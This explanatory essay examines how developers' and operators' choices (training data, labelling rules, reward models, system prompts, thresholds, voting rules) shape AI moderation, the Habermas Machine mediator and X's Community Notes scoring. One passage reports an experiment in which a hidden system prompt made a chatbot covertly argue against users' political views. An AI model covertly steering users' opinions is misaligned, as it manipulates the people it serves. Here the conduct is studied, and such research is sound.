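# Who sets the objectives of supposedly neutral AI systems

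## How people's choices enter an AI system that is called neutral

AI systems now do work that moderators, clerks and chairpersons once did, such as removing abusive posts, summarizing public consultations, mediating group discussions and answering questions about politics. Before a system handles any case, people have decided what text it learns from, which outputs earn a reward and where a cut-off sits. The companies and public bodies that run these systems still often describe them as neutral, usually meaning that no person with an opinion decides the individual case. The label also affects how people read the output. According to Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, participants in an experiment with an AI mediator tended to see its statements as more neutral than those of human mediators, and people who see them that way may question them less.

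Suppose a city is considering whether to close its main street to cars, and opens an online forum where residents post comments and vote on each other's ideas. An AI system removes abusive comments and, after a month, reports to the council what residents agree on. Software already does this kind of reporting. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, joined an online conversation about the area's future. Jigsaw, a Google unit, describes in *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* how its software sorted their ideas into topics, summarised them and picked out points of agreement.

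A choice point is a step in building or running a system where a person or organisation could have decided differently. The imagined forum has ten choice points. Most of these choices belong to either the developer (the organisation that trains the model) or the operator (the organisation that puts the model to use and writes its instructions). In this example, the operator is the city.

### From the commission to the instructions

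The city first sets *the task*. It can have the system remove only threats, or insults too, or anything uncivil. It can order a report on what residents agree on or one on their strongest objections, and a council that orders a report on agreement will hear little from a minority with a good argument. The city's question to residents also matters. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that the organisers in Bowling Green asked an open-ended question about what people wanted to see over the next 25 years. Asking "How should we close the main street?" would have led to a very different consultation, because it assumes that the street will close.

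The developer has usually chosen the training text long before the city gets in touch. In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. If campaigners for car-free streets have published far more than shopkeepers have, the model will probably put the campaigners' case more fluently, even though nobody planned it. Filters can also tilt the collection. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of C4, a large collection of web text. Its makers used a filter meant to remove harmful material, but it also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

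To remove abuse, the city needs a classifier, a model that assigns each comment to a category, "abusive" or "acceptable". The classifier learns from comments that people have already sorted, so people's choices enter through *the labellers and their instructions*. If most of the abusive examples contain swear words, the classifier will more often flag comments from whichever side swears more. For nearly a decade the standard tool for this job has been Perspective, a free scoring service from Jigsaw. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw's labelling instructions required only one of these traits. A blunt remark about the mayor that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic.

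Who does the labelling also matters. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, simulated moderator teams of different make-up using removal judgements by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 real comments. Moderation removed 22.5% of the toxicity that women perceived when men made up 10% of the team, and 12% when men made up 90%. A team that mirrored the US population still protected Black, lesbian, gay and bisexual users less than others. The simulations do not estimate what happens on any actual platform, but they hold every other rule constant, which would be hard to do in a study of a live platform.

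*The fine-tuning target* shapes how the model behaves. Fine-tuning is later training on chosen examples or ratings. If the people who pick the example summaries like a calm tone, the model may state the angrier side's points more weakly than that side meant them. Developers often automate the rating with a reward model, which they train on people's judgements to predict how those people would rate an output. A reward model can bring in preferences that no rater expressed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on two families of pretrained models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When the prompt was to name the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both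 on the same preference data. One-word answers are very different from a summary of a quarrel about parking, so such a lean might not show there. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that reward models trained only on truthfulness data still gave left-leaning statements higher scores than right-leaning ones in 11 of 12 cases.

The city writes at least part of *the system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before any user writes to it. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that the developer's instructions come first, the organisation that deploys the model adds its own, and these take precedence over what users type. A harmless-looking line such as "report constructive suggestions" favours residents who want something built over those who want the street left alone. Residents will probably never see that line, because operators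 seldom publish their system prompts, as Murray-Rust and colleagues note, and most platforms instruct the model to conceal them.

### Adding up votes and setting cut-offs

*The aggregation rule* is the formula that turns many people's ratings or rankings into one result. Suppose 60% of the forum's voters live in the outer districts and 40% in the centre. Free parking at the edge of the closed zone wins every vote in the outer districts and half the votes in the centre, for 80% overall. A bus every ten minutes wins every vote in the centre and half in the outer districts, for 70% overall, so it ranks below parking. A bridging algorithm is an aggregation rule that favours items approved by people who usually disagree. It might rank each idea by its approval in the area that likes it less, in which case the two ideas tie at 50%. The choice of formula can therefore change the result even if nobody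 at the city has a view on buses, because ranking by overall approval gives the larger area more weight.

The same thing happens with comment removals. In Chen and Lee's simulation, when one moderator decided on each comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual users were as well protected as other users once about 40% of the moderators were lesbian, gay or bisexual. When five moderators decided by majority vote, that share had to reach roughly 70%.

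If an AI model also writes a joint statement for the residents, the designer has to choose how it combines their opinions. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes AI agents that deliberate on behalf of their users, compared ten ways of turning the same opinions into one group statement. It found a trade-off between how well a statement represents the group and how easily somebody could act on it. The comparison covered only ten deliberations, and language models judged the results.

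*The threshold* is the score at which a system acts. A threshold of 80% includes parking in the report to the council but leaves out the buses, while a threshold of 70% includes both. These numbers are realistic. Gizmodo reported 2,370 ideas in Bowling Green on which at least 80% of respondents could agree, and the software's code, as quoted on a Japanese-language page titled *SensemakerにYouTubeの高評価だけ入れたらどうなる?*, sets the threshold for common ground at 70%.

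Comment removal needs a threshold as well. Perspective gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) counted a post as toxic from 0.2, while *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) mentions an earlier study that used 0.6. The lower threshold was chosen because toxic posts are rare and 0.2 gave a better balance between missed posts and false alarms than 0.1 did. A comment that scores 0.4 would count as toxic under the first threshold but not the second, so if one side's comments cluster around 0.4, the choice of threshold determines how many of them people get to read. The scale has no natural cut-off because, as Hartmann and colleagues explain, the score corresponds neither to severity nor to the share of labellers who would object.

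### Tests, edits and appeals

*The tests before release* depend on what the city counts as a pass. If it checks the classifier against labels from the same scheme that trained it, the test only shows that the classifier has learned the scheme. Hartmann and colleagues describe a more circular case in the development of language models, where Perspective filtered the training text and then graded the finished models, so models that shared its errors scored well. Jigsaw knew of some errors early on, because the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own evaluations. A test that reports errors for each group is much more likely to reveal such a fault than a single accuracy figure.

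*Later edits* can make any test out of date. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or change logs. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, around 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net drop of 49% in the prompts labelled toxic. A city that kept the same threshold would have become more lenient without anyone there deciding to. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with migration, so operators that rely on it have to choose a classifier again.

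The last choice is *the route of appeal*. A resident whose comment is removed may find an appeal button, a form or nothing, and the appeal may be reviewed by a person or by the same classifier. Even a generous route restores only the comments of people who use it, who are likely to have spare time and confidence in writing. A resident whose idea misses the agreement threshold by two points is worse off, since they get no notice and have nothing to appeal against.

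### Three claims that need different evidence

It is easy to slide from "somebody chose this" to "this swung the decision". Three claims get run together on the way.

A contract, a labelling guide or a line of code can show that somebody made a choice about how an AI system works. This establishes very little, because the same is true of every system. Every forum that removes comments, for example, has some kind of threshold for removing them.

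The stronger claim that a choice changed the output requires a comparison, such as a configuration test, which runs the same input through several defensible versions of a system to see whether the result changes. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on research that uses AI to label text. They repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rate for current ones may well be lower. Differences between tasks accounted for 21% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, while prompt wording accounted for less than 1%.

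That average understates the risk when an operator wants a particular answer, because the operator can choose the model and prompt most likely to give it. By picking among the tested models and prompts, a researcher could have reversed the direction of a true effect in 68.3% of cases. Wording may also matter far more in other settings. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite work in which the framing of the context explained about 90% of the variance in models' answers to a political-compass quiz.

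It is much harder to show that a choice changed a political outcome, meaning what people believe, how they vote or what a council does, than to show that it changed a system's output. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 users of a custom-built chatbot. For one group, a hidden system prompt told the chatbot to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The chatbot's output changed, but over eight weeks opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Much of the difference seems to be due to lack of opportunity,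 since 40% of the people assigned to the slanted chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers altered the platform to encourage talk about the economy.

However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes, after conversations that the researchers had arranged. Both findings can hold if such conversations persuade people but seldom happen unless someone arranges them. The city's report differs from both cases because it needs to reach only a few councillors, who then vote on the street. Even a proven shift in views would not settle whether the system is biased. Stray (2025) observes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that people sometimes change their minds because they have met a better argument.

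Each of the ten cases that follow has to face all three claims, one at a time.

### The same rule for everyone, or no gain for either side

"Neutral" can describe a procedure that applies the same rule to everyone or a result in which no side gains. (There are also several rival definitions of a neutral chatbot answer.) Suppose each side posts 500 comments in the forum and the classifier removes everything that scores above 0.6. Opponents of the closure are angrier, since some could lose their shops, and 60 of their comments are removed, compared with 15 from supporters. Everyone faced the same rule, but one side lost four times as many comments. To even out the numbers, the city would have to set a stricter cut-off for supporters than for opponents, so it would no longer be applying the same rule to everyone.

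Equal numbers of removals would also be weak evidence of neutrality. A classifier might remove 40 comments from each side while mistaking the opponents' slang for abuse and missing the supporters' politely worded threats.

Real platforms show the same gap between rule and result. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) examines Twitter accounts around the 2020 US election. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those that had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, and that difference held when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. The unequal suspensions therefore do not show that Twitter's rule was biased, though the researchers say their analysis does not rule out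 bias.

Community Notes, the system by which users of X attach corrections to posts, applies the same bridging algorithm to everyone, so a note appears only if people with differing views rate it helpful. Even so, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found 2.3 times as many flagged posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They conclude that the two groups differ in what they share. This is plausible because the algorithm requires agreement across parties, but it assumes that a post is misleading if a note on it is rated helpful.

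Political philosophers recognised the problem long before chatbots existed. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites John Rawls's view that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect cannot all hold at once, and that neutrality of effect is "undoubtedly impossible". Fisher, Appel and colleagues draw on earlier philosophical work in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) to argue that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. For example, if a city stopped moderating residents' posts to avoid taking sides, the loudest residents would gain an advantage and the others would post less.

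## The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator trained to win group approval

The Habermas Machine is an experimental AI system from Google DeepMind that writes a joint statement for people who disagree about a political question. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who saw democracy as citizens giving each other reasons. Participants write to the system privately and never address each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They published the training data and named the voting rule, so an outsider can identify many of the human choices built into the system.

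### From five opinions to one statement

Suppose five people consider whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16, one of the study's questions. Each has five minutes to write a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. A language model, called the generative model, then drafts 16 candidate group statements from all five paragraphs. The developers fine-tuned this model on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses one person's paragraph to predict how much that person would agree with a given candidate. Repeating this for every person and every candidate gives five predicted rankings of the 16 candidates.

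The software then runs a simulated election. It uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs, to combine the predicted rankings, and keeps only the winning draft. It repeats this to produce several winning drafts, which the five people read and rank themselves. The software then applies the Schulze method to their rankings to choose one.

Each person then writes a critique of the chosen statement. The generative model drafts revised versions from the opinions, the critiques and the chosen statement, and the same two-stage voting selects one. Finally, everyone says whether they prefer the first statement or the revised one. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

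Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The developers split participants' rankings into pairs of statements and trained the reward model to give the preferred statement in each pair a higher score, based on that participant's written opinion. The system therefore learns what people will endorse, and its training does not reward statements for being true. The developers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement.

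### What the experiments found

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator. These mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words against 105. Length affected the ratings, but the AI's statements still received higher endorsement after the researchers controlled for it statistically.

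That is a modest advantage on the measure that the AI's training rewarded. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They found no difference in whether the statements summed up the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The study therefore gives better evidence that people approve of the AI's statements than that the statements are fairer.

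Groups also ended less divided. Participants said before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high", and the researchers measured the gap between the percentages who agreed and disagreed in each group. A group split 3–2 scores 20 points and a group split 4–1 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In the first of the three main rounds of recruitment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

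Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their divisions did not shrink, which suggests that reading other people's views is not enough. But these people never talked to each other, so the comparison does not show how the system compares with ordinary conversation. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where a human mediator's statement had won, so a good joint statement may bring people's views closer whoever writes it.

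The researchers also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election did most to produce statements that groups endorsed strongly. In an earlier version of the system, fine-tuning contributed more than selection. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) reports that fine-tuning raised agreement by 0.40 on the scale of the paper's statistical model, while selecting drafts by predicted approval added 0.12. On unfamiliar topics the two gains were closer, at 0.35 and 0.26. How much selection helps probably depends on how good the drafts already are.

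### Minority views before and after the critiques

A mediator trained to win approval could write only what the majority thinks. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues placed the text of every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree" and estimated how much each side had contributed to the statements. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised one.

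The organiser's choice of how many rounds to run therefore has a measured effect on the statement. Skipping the critiques would save several minutes and lead the organiser to publish a statement closer to the majority's view. Participants preferred the revised statement in 64% to 68% of cases. The extra work they had put into it does not seem to be the only reason, because in a further experiment groups ranked the second batch of statements lower when the generative model wrote them without seeing the critiques.

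Although the text moved towards the minority, people's opinions moved on balance towards the majority. The majority side gained members in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20% to 26%. The weights are also averages, so they do not protect dissenters in any particular group.

The largest shifts in opinion came in an online citizens' assembly, for which the researchers recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, so the shifts did not all favour one political side. Views on Brexit did not change.

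A slant in the AI's statements could have caused these shifts, so the researchers tested whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side moved further towards agreeing. The estimated effect was in that direction but too weak to distinguish from chance. A strong effect therefore seems unlikely, though a test of this size could have missed a small one.

### Who wrote the questions and who rated the answers

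The developers wrote 175 sample questions and had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more in the same style. They reviewed the list for safety, clarity and the potential to stimulate diverse discussion, which left about 5,500. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this process lets a handful of designers and a language model set the political agenda. One sample question asks about increasing corporate taxes "further", which can suggest that they have already gone up a lot. The designers also removed questions likely to provoke extremist or offensive replies, but did not publish a definition of either term.

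Palomo Hernández concedes that participants could choose the questions themselves, because generating them is not strictly part of the machine. A city that used the system to discuss closing its main street would write its own question, so the city, rather than the developer, would be responsible if it was loaded. But the reward model would still have learned what people endorse from answers to the developers' questions.

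The Habermas Machine's training data came from more than 2,000 UK residents, whom the developers recruited through a crowdsourcing site, with too few people over 65. Their rankings taught the reward model what people with a given opinion tend to accept, and their quality ratings determined which statements the generative model learned to imitate. Bakker and colleagues warn that raters may judge a statement's quality by whether they agree with it, which could give more confident raters extra influence over the result.

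Results in the citizens' assembly were about as good as in the groups from the crowdsourcing site, so the skewed sample did no obvious harm overall. But the reward model may still predict some people's preferences less accurately than others'. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues note that language models may misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, in which case the ballots predicted for those people would be wrong.

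In the 2022 study, the researchers sometimes left one or two opinions out of the model's input without telling the group. On a seven-point scale, the people left out rated their agreement with the resulting statements 0.47 points lower than those whose opinions were included. They rated the statements' quality about the same as the others did, so a well-written statement can still fail to represent someone.

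### How the voting rule can change the winner

A hypothetical example shows why the aggregation rule matters. Five people score three statements from 1 to 7, and three of the people disagree with the other two.

| Statement | Score from each of three people | Score from each of two people | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

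A majority of three prefers A to both B and C, so A wins under pairwise majority. B wins if the rule is to choose the highest average, and C wins if the rule is to choose the best result for the worst-off person.

The Schulze method picks A. It counts how many people prefer each statement to each rival, and a statement that beats every rival one-to-one wins outright. If preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest win. A statement then wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back. The example has no circle, so A's two 3–2 victories are enough. The method uses only rankings, so the result is unaffected by the two people who gave A the lowest possible score.

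The 2022 system used a welfare function instead, a formula that turns each person's satisfaction into a single figure for the group. A setting called α determines how much weight the formula gives to the least satisfied. If u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of n people, the welfare of a statement is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, this is the plain average, or utilitarian rule. At 1, the n-th root of the product of the scores replaces the formula, which economists call the Bernoulli–Nash rule. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts, which is the Rawlsian rule, named after John Rawls. In the example, B wins when α is below 2, B and C tie at 2, and C wins above 2. A designer cannot choose α from the scores alone, because the choice depends on how much a group should give up for the sake of its unhappiest member.

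The developers have since given reasons for preferring rankings to averages. An average treats one person's 7 as equal to another's, which is hard to justify, and it lets people gain by exaggerating. If the two dissenters in the example lowered their ratings of B from 4 to 2, its average would fall to 4.4 and their favourite, C, would win. Under Schulze, the same change would have no effect, because they would still rank the drafts in the same order. The Schulze method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all the drafts.

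In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that the Schulze voting rule is wrong for finding common ground because it lets a slim majority override everyone else. If a model drafts 99 interchangeable neutral summaries and one that insults a minority, the insulting one wins even if only slightly more than half of the voters prefer it, because the rule treats the 99 neutral summaries as a single rival.

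They propose choosing from the proportional veto core, the set of statements that remains when every coalition has a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition of 40% can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. In the example, the two people who dislike A prefer both of the other statements, or two-thirds of the total, so they can block it. The other three people make up 60% of the group and can block C because they all prefer more than the required 40% of the statements to it, which leaves only B.

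In tests on statements and preferences that ChatGPT had generated for invented people, Schulze could pick statements far outside the core. It may do better with real groups. The veto rule also depends on someone's choice of model, because it measures a coalition's preferences against the range of statements that the model tends to draft.

### Whether changing the rule makes a difference in practice

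The developers answer such objections by saying that the rule is open to inspection. A human mediator weighs people's views by instinct, whereas anyone can look up the Schulze method and work out what result it will produce from a set of rankings. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call the aggregation rule a "transparent lever" and say a designer could adjust it to amplify minority voices.

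This is an advantage, but the developers' own evidence casts doubt on how much the choice of rule matters. Bakker and colleagues asked groups to rate statements that the system had selected under the utilitarian, Bernoulli–Nash and Rawlsian rules. None of the rules produced statements that did best by its own standard. In the only statistically significant difference, the least satisfied member preferred statements chosen under the utilitarian rule, which aims for the highest average, to those chosen under the Rawlsian rule, which aims to please that member.

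The researchers suggest that maximising the average had already raised the lowest ratings. Sixteen drafts from one model are also likely to resemble each other, so the choice of rule would make little difference. The invented example shows that the choice of rule can decide the result when the options differ sharply. The trial, which did not include the Schulze method, found no such effect on ratings in small groups with this model.

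If the drafts are too similar for the voting rule to matter, the generative model has more influence than the election. The developers accept that this needs attention, because the 2024 system only avoided exact duplicates and had no other mechanism to make the drafts diverse. For the reward model, they suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. This would let participants see a second choice the system makes that affects them, but it would also require them to check a ranking of 16 paragraphs.

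The rule could matter more in larger groups. To include 1,000 residents, the developers propose dividing them among 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results in two further stages. A view held by three people at every table has the support of 300 residents, but it could lose the vote at all 100 tables and never reach the second stage. Whether it survived would depend on how well each table's statement reflected the minority there. Chooi and colleagues want a rule that guarantees minorities this representation.

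### Agreement as the goal

The choice to aim for agreement governs all the others. Palomo Hernández argues that a discussion can succeed without agreement, for instance by showing that two sides want incompatible things, while the machine counts as a failure unless it produces a statement people accept. Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable". Palomo Hernández reads him as asking people to enter a discussion open to agreement and holding that every conclusion should remain open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together.

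The developers reply that common ground need not mean a shared opinion. A statement can say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people may endorse it as a fair account. This answers part of the objection, but the reward model still scores the statement by how many people are predicted to approve of it. An accurate account of a bitter disagreement will lose to a vaguer one that the group likes better. Even with approval as the target, the system often failed to win full agreement. In the 2022 study, at least one of its statements won everyone's support in 40.8% of rounds on questions that split the group. In the other rounds, no statement had everyone's support, so calling the result a consensus would have hidden someone's dissent.

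Palomo Hernández also describes the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian. That description fits the 2022 system, which maximised average approval, but not the 2024 one, because the Schulze method can choose a statement with a lower average, as it does with A in the example. The criticism that the designers chose a standard of fairness on everyone's behalf applies to both systems.

A broader charge is technosolutionism, the belief that technology can fix social problems. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, say that the machine is designed as if democracy's difficulties were matters of speed, cost and scale. It gathers individuals who write alone, and leaves out the parties, unions and movements through which people put pressure on governments. They call the result "deliberation without citizens" and suspect that large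 technology companies develop such tools partly to improve their image. They infer this motive from the companies' incentives, and neither paper reports observations of the system in use. The experiments' design directly supports their point about isolation, because participants could not answer each other.

Communications of the ACM adds that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other more. The developers now agree that private mediation may lose some of that trust and respect, although they report that participants almost never felt pressure to adopt a particular view. Their report does little to settle the same critic's worry that people are less likely to question a statement that seems neutral. The outside raters' judgments give that worry some support, since they thought the AI's statements sounded less like one person's opinion but did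 not find them fairer.

### Handing the discussion to AI agents

Work from 2026 has extended the design more than it has repeated the original experiments. *Habermolt* keeps the Schulze method, but the users' AI agents write the opinions, draft the statements and rank them. Of the ten methods it compared, this setup produced the most representative statements. Counting the same rankings with a different formula gave a similar result.

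The wording of a prompt made a much bigger difference. When a single model wrote the group's statement directly from the opinions, AI judges rated the statement easier to act on if the model had been told to be specific. One judge's score rose from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5, and another's from 1.4 to 2.9. An operator could change such an instruction without altering the published voting rule.

The agents also made their users sound alike. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same phrase. Users can revise the opinions their agents submit, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted one on the platform had ever done so.

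## Community Notes, its scoring formula and X's own AI writers

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a US pilot called Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's. Like the Habermas Machine, the system tests text by approval, in this case from people who usually disagree, but its results reach the public within hours. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system for X, cites Slaughter and colleagues' finding that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. A choice that keeps a note from appearing can therefore affect how far a false claim spreads.

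### The formula and its threshold

Contributors rate a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the core model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = global intercept + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global intercept is the general level of ratings across the platform, and the rater intercept is how generously one person rates notes in general. The two factors place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoint. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides, so it accounts for the part of a rating that comes from shared opinions. The note intercept is how helpful people find the note after the model accounts for the other terms. X uses it as the note's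 score and shows notes that score at least 0.40.

The software looks for the set of values that best reproduces all the ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. People who like the same notes end up with similar factors.

Suppose the global intercept is 0.3 and all rater intercepts are zero. Eighty raters have a factor of +1 and twenty have a factor of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, they can give ratings that fall between the three real options.

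| Note | Rating from each of the 80 | Rating from each of the 20 | Average rating | Note factor | Note intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 | Shown |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Withheld |

Both groups like note A equally, so its note factor is zero and its intercept is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. For note B, the intercept plus the note factor must equal 0.7 to match the eighty, and the intercept minus the note factor must equal −0.1 to match the twenty. The intercept is therefore 0.3 and the note factor 0.4. X would show A and withhold B, even though B has the higher average.

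B's score depends on the midpoint between the two groups' ratings, so adding enthusiastic supporters would not raise it, even if the groups numbered 99 and 1. B could appear only if the twenty raised their rating from 0.2 to 0.4. Under the Schulze method, B would beat A by 80 votes to 20.

The example leaves out regularisation, a penalty on large values that limits the influence of a few ratings. X penalises large intercepts more heavily than large factors, so when the ratings fit either explanation, the model tends to attribute approval to shared viewpoint and the note gets a lower score. People chose this cautious setting, and they also chose the threshold. B would appear if the threshold were 0.30. The people responsible are easy to identify, because *The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, describes their own roles in designing the system.

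X has added many rules to this core formula. Notes that score below −0.05 can be marked Not Helpful, and those between that score and the Helpful threshold keep the label Needs More Ratings. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to appear, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes have fewer. X also filters ratings by each contributor's record. Later versions of the code adjust for confidence and fit separate models for some topics.

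Another filter blocks notes whose early support comes mostly from one side. According to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 study by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, such a note can have dozens of mostly positive ratings and still not appear. In comments to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, researchers mention that X began piloting a new way of scoring notes in November 2025, after critics complained that notes appeared too late.

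### Corrections that readers never see

A rule that requires agreement will withhold accurate corrections when the two sides dispute the facts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) measured this in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, using all 1.9 million notes written up to March 2025 and data on political positions in 13 countries. As its designers intended, the formula identified the main political divisions in those countries and selected notes with support across them. As a result, it left polarising posts uncorrected more often. Notes about recent elections in the US, the UK, France and Germany did worse than other notes.

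*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The claims rested on screenshots of the Associated Press website as it updated its totals. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed them. People and AI systems wrote Community Notes on the claims, but none of the notes got through the rating process.

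Before the US midterms in November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that 93.1% of the false election claims it examined on X had no note, as reported in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). The figure combines claims that nobody wrote a note about with claims whose notes the formula withheld, so a lower threshold would have added notes to only some of them. Notes are also less effective when they appear late. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite evidence that a note cuts reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than 10% after about 48 hours.

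DiResta still supports the idea of Community Notes, because a correction from a crowd may persuade people who distrust professional fact-checkers. A lower threshold for displaying notes would risk losing some of these people's trust, since more of the displayed notes would have support from only one side. The formula can't determine how many missed corrections are acceptable to keep that trust.

Meta faced a similar choice when it ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and put Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its *Community Notes* page states that "Meta does not decide what gets rated or written – the community does." That may be true of individual notes, but Meta decided to replace professionals with volunteers, and it tests whether raters hold different views, based partly on how they rate things. The change affected the kind of correction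 people get. After the midterms, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that the volunteers behaved differently from professional fact-checkers.

### Whether contributors rate honestly

The formula works only if people report what they really think of a note. In September 2022, Twitter tied contributors' standing to the outcomes of the notes they rate and write. A new contributor must now earn a minimum Rating Impact score before writing notes. The score rises when the contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it does not. Writers can no longer submit notes if at least three of their latest five end up as Not Helpful. Only ratings given before a note has a status count towards the score, so contributors cannot copy a known result, but they can still rate to match the result they expect.

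Alimohammadi and colleagues suspected that people do guess. They ran X's published code week by week on the public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 to estimate each rater's factor, then compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there were closer to the centre. People who had been rating before the change shifted more than newcomers did, so newcomers do not seem to explain the whole shift.

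The researchers also followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change. The correlation between their ratings and the product of the rater's and the note's factors fell from 0.792 to 0.525, so viewpoint now predicted their ratings less well. Among raters on the minority side, the share of ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the trend among other raters.

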